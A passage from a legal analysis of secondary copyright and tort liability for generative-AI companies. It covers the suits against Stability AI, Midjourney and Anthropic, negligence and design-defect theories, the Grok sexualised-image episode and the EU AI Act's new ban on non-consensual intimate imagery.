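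For platform C, which hosts adapters, the closest precedent is Fung's "Box Office Movies" page. C would risk liability for inducement if it asked users to upload adapters for the characters in this month's films, or gave prizes for the most accurate ones. If an uploader names a file "Elsa" and adds sample prompts, the encouragement comes from the uploader, who may be personally inducing infringement. A tag that users invent is also weaker evidence against C than a category that C creates and promotes.

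The classmate cannot sue for copyright inducement unless she owns the copyright in the photograph, but similar evidence could help her in a state that follows the *Restatement of Torts*, where encouraging a wrong can also lead to liability. An app that teaches users to make sexual images from strangers' holiday photographs encourages the conduct that harmed her, though she would still have to connect that encouragement with what D did.

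### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over the image model Stable Diffusion. Their inducement claims are against Stability and Runway, which distributed versions of the model. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let both claims proceed.

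The artists argue, in part, that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work, so anyone who downloads it copies that work too. They also cite a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Stability called this an isolated use of one word. Judge Orrick considered the statement together with academic studies in which models had reproduced training images. He distinguished the video recorder in *Sony v. Universal* because Stable Diffusion was allegedly built largely from copyrighted works and necessarily invoked them when it operated. At that stage, he could infer that its makers had designed it to facilitate infringement. Stability maintained that reproduction was a glitch rather than a design, and he left that question to be decided on the evidence.

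The claim against Runway was weaker because the artists had no comparable statement from anyone there. The judge still found the claim sufficient because Runway had helped train the model, and therefore knew how the model allegedly used the images, and had distributed it through popular coding websites and in its own products.

Both claims would be harder to win today. *Cox* requires active encouragement through specific acts, and *Hikma* makes it harder to base a complaint on descriptions of a product. Saying that a model can recreate its training images describes a capability without encouraging anyone to use it. The remark could still help prove Stability's intent if other evidence points the same way. The reasoning about Runway looks most vulnerable, because distributing a product while knowing how it works is roughly what Sony did with the Betamax. The artists might do better with their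 theory that the weights contain copies, because a claim of direct infringement would not depend on encouragement.

The court has not tested any of this against evidence. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), Judge Orrick postponed until 17 February 2027 the hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial.

### The studios against Midjourney

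Midjourney is developer, deployer and host at once, because it trains its own image models, sells them through its own service and displays users' pictures on its website. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued it for direct and secondary infringement. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, which the court has joined to the first.

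Several of the complaint's allegations match the checklist. Midjourney allegedly uses the studios' characters to market its service. It blocks some violence and nudity but, according to the complaint, took no similar steps to protect copyright when the studios asked. It made $300 million in 2024. Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025) describes subscriptions from $10 to $120 a month, with more computing time on the more expensive plans, and an "Explore" page of users' pictures that Midjourney uses to promote itself.

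The prices are weak evidence, because a subscriber who draws landscapes pays the same as one who draws Darth Vader. Selective filtering is stronger evidence and recalls LimeWire, but a company can have other reasons for blocking nudity first, and under footnote 12 the missing filter cannot support the claim on its own. The studios' best evidence is probably the promotion, though its strength depends on how pictures reach the Explore page. The Center for Art Law says that the page shows selected pictures, while Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* says that Midjourney places many of them there automatically. If employees chose pictures of Yoda to attract subscribers, that is a specific act by Midjourney, but software that posts whatever users have made looks more like the users' own display.

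Sterne Kessler also mentions an example from the complaint in which the prompt was only "Superhero fight scene". The example shows how readily the model allegedly produces protected characters, but it does not fit inducement well, because nobody encouraged the user to ask for a protected character. It is better evidence that Midjourney made the copy itself.

According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), Midjourney argues that its terms forbid infringement, that people have lawful reasons to depict popular characters, and that it cannot tell which users lack such reasons. The company also says that the studios should have sent takedown requests for particular pictures. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the case, the studios respond that Midjourney showed it could protect copyright when it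 introduced some measures after launching a video tool. Adding a filter late suggests that the company now wants to discourage infringement, but it also makes the earlier lack of one look more like a choice.

In July 2026 Midjourney invoked *Cox* and asked the court to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim without examining the evidence. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that the motion ignored their vicarious liability claim (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney answered two weeks later that the studios had only pieced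 together bare assertions and other people's actions.

The studios are in a stronger position than the New York Times because they alleged from the start that Midjourney promoted itself with their characters. The Times tried to add new contributory theories only after *Cox*, and was refused. At this stage, one well-described promotion could be enough for the studios' claim to survive, though proving it later would be harder. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) listed the motion as still pending on 17 October, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claim will continue.

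### Whether the rule punishes candour

StreamCast's own statements helped its opponents. Its chief technology officer reportedly said that the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get into the news. Companies with legal departments are now unlikely to put such a statement in writing. After the ruling, CCBJ's *Supreme Court Allows Liability for Inducing Copyright Infringement* advised companies not to say or do anything that might later look like encouragement.

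Critics can therefore object that inducement liability falls on candid companies, while those that word their advertising carefully can escape it. Suppose two apps have the same model, customers, filters and revenue, but one advertises "Draw any Disney character" and the other "Draw any character". Disney loses as much from an infringing picture made with either app, but only the first is clearly at risk of liability.

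One reply is that the advertising itself does some harm. An advertisement for Disney characters attracts people who would not otherwise have thought of copying them, and may persuade some that copying is allowed. Stopping such advertisements is worthwhile even if the product stays the same. It is also easy, since a company can change a slogan without redesigning its model.

Careful public wording is not a complete defence either. The unpublished advertisement counted against StreamCast, and a promise not to infringe did not protect Lime Group. Courts can also look at templates, hidden prompts and featured pictures, which are harder to change than slogans because they help to sell the product. Fenwick's *Supreme Court Clarifies 'Skinny Label' Induced Infringement Standard, Backing Generic Drugmakers* notes that in *Hikma* the Court declined to require express encouragement, so a claimant may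 still be able to prove encouragement by implication. If the second app's only sample pictures are of Elsa, Yoda and Iron Man, the words "any character" will not hide that it encourages users to copy protected characters.

The rule doesn't have to punish honesty about risks either. A developer that publishes a report on how often its model reproduces protected characters is disclosing a defect, and *Hikma* gives it a good argument that this is not encouragement. The report is more likely to help people who are trying to fix the problem than people who want to generate those characters. Private messages are more dangerous, because a hostile lawyer can quote them out of context. Companies may respond by discussing misuse only by phone or only with lawyers present, which makes it harder for their engineers to deal with it.

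The objection still applies to a company that says nothing. If users discover that B's app draws film characters, and spread the word on forums that B does not run, B can collect their subscriptions without having encouraged anyone. Under footnote 12, a court cannot treat the missing filter as encouragement, and under *Cox* it cannot rely on what B knows. An inducement rule can therefore stop B from advertising infringement without giving it any reason to block prompts.

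## Control over users and profit from their misuse

Under the rule of vicarious liability, a company can be liable for its users' copyright infringement even if it neither knew about the infringement nor encouraged it. The copyright owner must prove that the company had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. Deployer B therefore cannot defend itself on the ground that it said nothing about what its app can draw.

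The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) that the rule grew out of an employer's liability for its staff. Copyright courts have extended it to contractors, stallholders and customers. The general law of civil wrongs mostly has not, so the rule is little use to the classmate, because student D is B's customer, not its employee.

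### From dance halls to AOL

Judges still start from the older examples of the landlord and the dance hall. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant is not liable for copyright infringement the tenant commits there. The owner of a dance hall is liable when a band plays songs there without a license, because the owner controls the premises and the music brings in paying customers.

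The Second Circuit drew that contrast in *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963). A department store had let another business run its record counter, which sold bootlegs. The store could supervise the counter's staff and took a percentage of every sale, bootleg or legitimate. The court held the store liable on that basis, without proof that it knew the counter was selling bootlegs.

*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) loosened the required link between infringement and the defendant's profit. A flea market operator took no commission on the pirated recordings that its stallholders sold, but earned money from admission, parking and food. The Ninth Circuit held that this income could still be a direct financial benefit from the infringement, because the cheap recordings were a "draw" for paying visitors.

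Online, the same reasoning counted against Napster, whose future revenue depended on attracting more users, but not against America Online (AOL). AOL gave its subscribers access to a forum where someone had posted infringing copies. In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that anyone had subscribed because of those copies, or had cancelled once AOL blocked them. The court said that flat fees normally don't count as profit from infringement unless the service is valuable because it gives access to infringing material.

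### Why Cox's monthly fees were not enough

The jury in the *Cox* litigation found the internet provider vicariously as well as contributorily liable. The trial judge upheld that finding because Cox had left repeat infringers connected so it could keep collecting their fees. One employee had proposed giving a customer another chance, noting that he paid $317.63 a month.

The Fourth Circuit reversed because Cox profited from selling subscribers internet access, not from their infringement. Subscribers paid the same fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned just as much if all of them had stopped infringing.

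Sony also argued that the chance to infringe drew customers to Cox. About 13 percent of the traffic on Cox's network was peer-to-peer, and more than 99 percent of that was infringing. But people need the internet for many reasons, and Sony had no evidence that anyone chose Cox over a competitor because it was lenient. Sony further argued that infringers paid more. Customers with 20 or more notices paid more on average than customers with one or two. The court replied that households also buy faster connections for films, games and several users at once, and that Sony's own expert did not claim to know why anyone had bought one.

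The decision is persuasive for internet access. A provider that keeps a known infringer for his fees does profit from tolerating him, but it would profit in the same way from a customer who used the connection for fraud or blackmail. If ordinary fees were enough, the provider would meet the profit requirement for almost anything its customers did.

The court did not decide whether Cox could supervise its subscribers. When Sony took the vicarious claim to the Supreme Court, Cox Communications (2024) argued that every appeals court to consider such claims against online service providers had rejected them for lack of a direct financial benefit. That argument is harder to defend if Napster counts as an online service provider. The Supreme Court took up only the contributory claim, so its 2026 decision did not change the vicarious test.

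### Who has control

In *Napster*, the leading case on control online, the court held that the power to block users for any reason is evidence of the right and ability to supervise them. A company with that power must use it to the fullest extent to avoid liability, but the power extends only as far as the system's current architecture allows. Napster could search the file names in its index but could not listen to the songs.

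A developer that runs a closed model has little hope of showing that it lacks control over its users. Ben Anderson's note on AI platforms and secondary liability, written for a New York University law journal, cites OpenAI's terms, which let the company suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. If D reaches developer A's model through B's app, A may not be able to close D's account, but it can still refuse the prompt or block the picture. B can do both and also close the account.

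An open-weight developer can do none of this once D has a copy of the model. Its licence may forbid infringement, which gives it a legal right to object, but the test also requires the practical ability to stop the conduct. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that being able to stop processing payments for infringing websites did not give card companies the ability to supervise those sites. A developer that can only write to people who misuse its weights has even less power over them.

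The closest precedent for open weights is *Grokster*, in which the trial judge and the Ninth Circuit both rejected vicarious liability because the companies had no way to supervise people who were already using their software. The Supreme Court then set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision on the ground of inducement and said it did not need to consider the vicarious claim. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning remains plausible, but its decision is no longer binding.

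Whether platform C, which hosts adapters, has control depends on whose infringement is at issue. C can supervise uploading because it can delete a file and ban its uploader, but it has no control over the picture D makes at home with a downloaded file.

### When the chance to infringe is a draw

Most of the argument about AI services will probably concern money, because their ways of charging differ so much.

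| How the business earns money | What the studio would have to prove |
|---|---|
| A fee for each image | Users paid for infringing images |
| A flat subscription | Users joined, stayed or paid more because they could infringe |
| A free tier beside a paid one | The chance to infringe attracts free users, some of whom later pay |
| Free use, with advertising | Infringing material attracts the visitors whom advertisers pay to reach |
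| Free use, with no income | Some other direct financial benefit, which will rarely exist |

B's fee for each image resembles the department store's percentage. The store was liable even though it earned the same percentage on legitimate records, which weakens any objection by B that it would have earned the same fee if D had asked for a castle. In October 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted a similar argument from the music publishers in their first suit against Anthropic. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid once when an API customer requested their lyrics and again when the model produced them. However, the court was ruling only on the complaint, and the judge also relied on the allegation that lyrics attracted customers.

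Suppose B charges D $10 a month and pays A four cents for each picture. If D makes 50 pictures of Elsa, A earns $2 more and B $2 less. A has the more direct interest in each infringement, even though B deals with D and A may not know that D exists. To show that B profits from the infringement, the studio would have to prove that B's subscribers signed up, or stayed, partly because they could get pictures of Elsa.

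Profit from misuse is easier to prove for some products than for others. A general chatbot resembles internet access, since people subscribe to it for work, homework and recipes. A birthday-card app that is popular because it draws film characters is more like the flea market. More expensive plans that only add computing time are weak evidence by themselves, for the reason the Fourth Circuit gave about faster connections.

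Law firm Akerman suggests that the link to profit may be weak where wrongful uses are a tiny part of the total. Anderson notes that courts do not require the draw to be large in proportion to the business. Both can be right, because no minimum share applies but a small draw is harder to detect. The best evidence would be how customers responded to a change in the service. If B installs a filter for film characters and a tenth of its subscribers cancel that week, the studio has the kind of proof that was missing in the AOL case. Unfortunately, the risk of producing such proof also gives B a reason not to try the filter.

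Infringement must also be what draws the customers. Anderson gives the example of users who rushed to OpenAI's GPT-4o image tool in 2025 to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Copyright does not protect a style, so the rush alone does not show demand for infringing pictures, though Anderson thinks some users probably also copied Ghibli's characters. In the Ninth Circuit, copyright owners must also connect the profit to infringement of their own works, not to infringement in general. Disney might be able to do this for Elsa, but an illustrator whom few of B's customers have heard of probably could not, even if the app copied her drawings every day.

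A business that offers free use still has a financial interest if it expects to earn from that use later. Anderson regards a free tier as marketing for the paid one, and Napster's service was also free. A university that gives its model away and earns nothing from it is in a much safer position, as is a volunteer-run host. A free host that carries advertisements may not be, because a large library of Disney adapters could attract visitors and increase its advertising revenue.

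### The publishers' second suit against Anthropic

On 28 January 2026, the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic again, along with two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) concerns downloads from pirate libraries and the training and output of newer Claude models. It lists 20,517 works in the claims about training and output. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would total almost $3.1 billion, consistent with the figure of over $3 billion that Fortune (2026) reports.

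The complaint originally included a claim that Anthropic was vicariously liable for infringement by Claude's users. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had control because it could monitor prompts and replies, retrain the model and terminate access. This part of the claim was strong, and Anthropic had not disputed control when it asked the court to dismiss the similar claim in the first suit. As evidence of profit, the publishers cited subscriptions, API fees charged by the word, and the appeal of lyrics to customers. They also cited billions of dollars of investment and the licence fees that Anthropic had avoided paying. Those last two points are weaker, because investors were not paying for particular users' infringements, and Anthropic avoided the licence fees through its own alleged copying.

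No court decided whether the claim was valid. In April the publishers moved to drop both secondary claims in their first suit. Days later Judge Eumi Lee wrote in her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) that the vicarious claim in the second suit relied on "nearly verbatim allegations". She told the parties to discuss withdrawing it too. She then approved its withdrawal without prejudice, according to *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, in which Wieduwilt relays a report by Digital Music News. The publishers could therefore try to bring that claim again, which they cannot do with the claims in the first suit.

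Wieduwilt attributes the withdrawal to *Cox*. *Cox* may have contributed, but the judge's order is a more immediate explanation. The publishers may also have doubted that they could prove users had infringed.

The rest of the suit continues in reduced form. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright information, and that Amodei asked it to dismiss the claim that he was directly liable for downloads he allegedly directed employees to make. Anthropic did not ask the court to dismiss the claims about its training or its own downloads. A judge later dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims,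 For Now*.

The film studios' case against Midjourney may now be a better test, because their vicarious liability claim is still pending and Midjourney runs its own model, can close accounts and charges for access.

### The cost of keeping control

Anderson argues that, under this rule, the powers that let a closed-model developer prevent misuse also expose it to vicarious liability, while a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up those powers and faces much less risk of liability. He worries that the law may "reward a lack of oversight" and discourage companies from governing their models responsibly.

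The argument is strongest for a developer that has already decided to publish its model's weights. The developer could keep a connection to users' copies to deliver better safeguards, but that connection might give a court evidence of control that it would otherwise lack. A company that already runs a closed service gains little by moderating less, because its power to close accounts is evidence of control whether or not it uses that power, and moderation reduces the number of infringements it could be liable for. Few companies would publish their weights just to avoid vicarious claims, since they would lose the income from charging for access.

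Besides supporting independent research, protecting open release makes it easier for new competitors to enter the market, as Anderson mentions. But he thinks it could be a grave mistake to let developers disclaim responsibility when others use powerful tools for illicit purposes, and he notes that some academics oppose the open release of language models that are likely to infringe on a significant scale.

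A developer that says it lacks control over a model's users did have control until it published the weights. It chose to release the model, and it could have tested the model, removed material from the training data or kept the weights private. The law can judge that choice, but the vicarious liability test is poorly suited to doing so. In *Grokster*, the trial judge rejected the argument that the companies had control because they could have designed their software differently. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but they have no equally settled rule for treating a company that deliberately gives up control as if it still had it.

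Suppose one developer spends months training its model not to draw film characters before publishing the weights, while another removes a working filter and then publishes. Neither can supervise users after release, so neither is likely to be vicariously liable. A court could distinguish between them only under a rule about the care they took before release, which is close to the reform Anderson proposes.

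## Failing to install reasonable safeguards

A developer that removes a working filter and then publishes its model's weights may have been careless, even if it did not want anyone to misuse the model and can no longer control the copies. Negligence law, which deals with carelessness, is part of the general law of civil wrongs, so it helps the classmate more than the cartoon studio. The studio's US copyright claim over a user's picture cannot rest on a missing filter alone.

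### When someone else does the harm

To win a negligence claim against deployer B, the classmate must prove that B owed her a duty of care, that B did less than a reasonable business would have, and that this caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. B can dispute each point because student D made the picture.

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, but this changes when their own conduct creates the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another motorist's car onto the central divider, killing the motorist. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving by young listeners was a foreseeable result of the contest.

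B built and sold the tool that made the picture, so its position is closer to the radio station's than to the passer-by's. A court might still find that B had no duty. Courts have often refused to hold gun manufacturers liable in negligence for shootings by criminals, partly because the manufacturers had no dealings with the criminals. B, however, does deal with D and can refuse the request.

The misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable business would expect some users to upload photographs of people they know and ask for sexual images, even if B did not foresee D in particular.

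B next argues that D's deliberate wrong broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but not when the defendant was careless because it failed to guard against that very wrong. A hotel that leaves room keys on an unattended counter cannot put all the blame on the thief. Similarly, if a filter is meant to stop people like D, then D's conduct is a poor excuse for not having one. B's argument is stronger if B had a good filter and D spent a week defeating it.

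The type of harm may be the biggest obstacle to the classmate's claim. Many US states restrict negligence claims for distress without physical injury or danger. Her injury is mainly humiliation and fear, so she could lose even if she proves that B was careless.

### Defective design

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The claimant normally has to identify the alternative, such as a guard over a mower's blade. Some states also let claimants argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

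Judges developed this law for physical goods, so it does not fit software neatly. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The judge treated the company's app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. Design claims can also avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing it as a product designer and not as the publisher of anyone's message.

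### What a filter costs

Negligence and design-defect law both weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose B's app makes a million pictures a month, and 1,000 of them are sexual images of people who have not consented. B can choose between two filters. Each lawful picture a filter blocks causes its user, on average, a dollar's worth of inconvenience.

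| Each month | Ordinary filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrongful pictures stopped | 900 | 990 |
| Lawful pictures blocked | 4,995 | 49,950 |
| Total cost, including blocked lawful pictures | $24,995 | $69,950 |

The ordinary filter costs about $28 for each wrongful picture it stops. Hardly anyone would value the harm to the classmate at less than that, so B is careless if it installs no filter. Moving from the ordinary filter to the strict one costs another $44,955 and stops only 90 more wrongful pictures, or about $500 for each, even though the strict filter's overall average is only $71. A jury might well think the extra $500 worthwhile. But if the blocked pictures include medical illustrations worth $20 each to their users, the cost of each extra wrongful picture stopped rises to about $10,000, and reasonable people could disagree about whether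 the strict filter is worthwhile.

The answer also depends on the harm the safeguard would prevent. If the studio loses a $5 licence fee whenever someone puts its character on a birthday card, a filter that costs $28 for each card it stops is not worth installing. Businesses have to guess at most of these numbers, and the harm from a humiliating picture has no market price. The exercise is still useful because the claimant has to specify a precaution and the company has to count the harm to people who are not its customers.

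If Developer A publishes its model's weights, users can switch off any filter that comes with them. One alternative is to filter the training data. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Stability AI said in 2022 it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, to limit the model's ability to produce child abuse images. Some users protested, and one called the change censorship. Researchers later found that a more recent Stability model produced a higher proportion of sexual content, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it.

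This is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Version 2's unpopularity is harder to interpret. The loss to artists who could no longer draw nudes is a drawback of the design, but the loss to people who wanted illegal images is not. Version 2 was also worse at imitating named artists, so filtering sexual content may explain only part of its unpopularity.

### Anderson's proposal

Anderson would replace copyright law's staple-article rule, which protects products with substantial lawful uses, with the same kind of comparison. He takes the idea from Menell and Nimmer, who argued that the Supreme Court should have applied product-defect law in *Sony v. Universal*. A court would decide whether a safer design was feasible when the company released the product, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed the loss of usefulness. Menell and Nimmer thought Sony would still have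 won, because the feasible changes to the Betamax would have seriously hampered lawful users and done little for copyright owners.

Unlike a video recorder, an AI service changes after the sale, so Anderson extends the test to what a company does as well as what it builds. Anderson calls the result "RAD-plus", after "reasonable alternative design". A court could consider whether the company filtered prompts and outputs, and whether it tracked repeat offenders and eventually cut them off. It could also consider red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Anderson would even let a court count it against a developer if the developer refused to let outside researchers study its model.

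In return, companies that met the standard would get some protection from vicarious liability, which would address his complaint that keeping control increases a company's legal risk.

Anderson admits that the technology moves so fast that courts would struggle to decide which designs were available and reasonable at a given time. A case about a picture made this year may not reach trial for three years, and by then much better filters could make the company's original choice look careless. Claimants also need to know what safeguards other companies use, and most companies do not publish the details. Courts can order disclosure, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough for the case to continue.

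The test would also hold AI companies to a higher standard than they face now, which could discourage development. Anderson thinks this fear may be overblown because so much capital is invested in AI. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but not for a university laboratory or a five-person start-up, which could not afford to defend its choice of filter before a jury. A court could expect less of small developers, although the people harmed by their users suffer just as much.

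The proposal's more basic problem is that *Cox* left only two routes to contributory copyright liability, and unreasonable design is not one of them. Congress would therefore have to enact the test. State courts could apply such a test without an act of Congress in a case like the classmate's.

### Grok on X

In the largest known episode of this kind, a single corporate group was developer, deployer and host. Elon Musk's company xAI built the image model and offered it through its chatbot, Grok, and X, the group's social network, hosted the results. From late 2025, X users could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask it to alter the photo, for example by putting the person in a bikini.

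Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures from about 4.6 million that Grok had made. The group estimated that from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Almost 30 percent of the sexualised images of children that the group found were still public at least a week later.

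These figures are extrapolations, and not all sexualised images are illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but the estimate doesn't support that much certainty. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, a reasonable company would have expected the problem and checked for it.

Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Later tests allegedly found that Grok could still produce sexualised images in some circumstances.

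Countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK opened investigations or imposed temporary bans. The European Commission began an investigation, still open in early December 2026, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

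### Who answers for Grok's pictures

xAI blames its users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child abuse images, the first case of its kind according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In November the company, which had merged with Musk's SpaceX and changed its name, said that people who made such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards. It added that it now screens every prompt and every output.

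Oregon and Virginia sued the group that month. Oregon relies on its consumer protection law, so its claim concerns both what the companies told the public and how they built Grok. According to Silverman, the state alleges that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how people bypassed its restrictions. Oregon also cites a "Spicy" mode, which turned pictures into sexualised video clips and allegedly helped Grok stand out from competitors.

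Some of Oregon's evidence is ambiguous. xAI and X sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or both. The repair in January suggests that the companies could have acted earlier. US federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but they do allow it as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that.

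Victims have also sued xAI, which has tried to use its terms of service to decide where the cases are heard. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York, and xAI sued her in Texas for breaking the terms she had accepted, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge has refused to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas. People who appear in photographs may never have used Grok, in which case they have not accepted its terms.

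The lawsuit most relevant to app wrappers began on 16 March 2026, when three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California. They allege that someone made sexual images of them when they were girls. WEKU (2026) reports that he used an app allegedly powered by xAI's model, rather than Grok or X. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say that xAI profited from licensing its model to such apps while refusing to adopt the industry's standard measures against child abuse material.

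xAI could answer that the app's maker dealt with the user and should have installed the filter. That is a weak answer if the app sent its requests to xAI's servers. A developer that already checks requests from its own chatbot can apply the same check to requests from a wrapper at little extra cost, and it has no reason to assume that every customer has a good filter. Two businesses can also be negligent over the same picture, so the wrapper's carelessness would not necessarily excuse the developer.

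In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app on the man's phone relied on Stability's image tools. They also added claimants from Wyoming and Wisconsin. The claims now include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right the public shares). Michigan Public quotes Stability as saying it has robust safeguards and takes its ethical responsibilities seriously.

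When an app is a wrapper around another company's model, a victim sees only the picture, and perhaps the app's name, and cannot tell which company's model made it. Unless the teenagers can show that a particular model produced or contributed to the images, they may be unable to prove that its developer's carelessness harmed them. Of the two developers named, xAI could have refused the requests if it ran its own model. The case against Stability, whose models people download, depends on choices it made before release, including its alleged retreat from the filtering in version 2.

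The Wyoming plaintiff's claim concerns Grok itself. Her stepfather allegedly used it to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child, and xAI sent the clearing house a single report about her, without the images. Her lawyer says the police told her that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive than other models. If she proves this, it would suggest that competitors had found a safer design, and 7,000 files would have given xAI many chances to notice the misuse. The comparison has limits, since Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether xAI or Stability was negligent or supplied a defective product.

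### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required reasonable safeguards against sexual images of this kind, whether or not a victim sues. The rule covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It was not in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

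Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final wording, which prohibits three kinds of conduct. One is a provider marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, which applies to B if it sells an undressing app. If B says the app is only for consenting adults, it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A tick-box for the uploader is unlikely to be enough.

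The second prohibition applies to systems with other purposes, such as chatbots and photo editors. A provider breaks it by marketing a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and users can obtain it without significant technical modification. Under the third prohibition, deployers, as the Act defines them, may not use a system to make such material. This doesn't cover D because his use is private, so only other laws, such as national criminal law, can apply to him.

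The recitals, which explain the rules, are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They suggest safeguards for each stage of a system's life:

- **In training:** cleaning the data and training the model to refuse.
- **In operation:** safe prompt design, checks on prompts, controls on outputs, and software that classifies and filters content.
- **In dealing with users:** usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it.

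A provider does not have to adopt every safeguard. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

This is close to Anderson's test, except that a regulator brings the case instead of an injured claimant. The classmate would not have to prove that B's carelessness harmed her, but she would not receive the fine and would still need a claim under national law to get compensation. The maximum fine for the company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

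The definition of intimate material is narrower than people might expect from the public outcry over Grok. It excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would not cover many bikini pictures of adults. It also excludes cartoonish depictions.

For A, much depends on the difference between a model and a system, because the ban applies to AI systems and the Act defines general-purpose models separately. A chatbot with an image tool is plainly a system. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has supplied just a model, and that the duty falls on whoever builds a system around it. An open-source licence does not by itself help the developer, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

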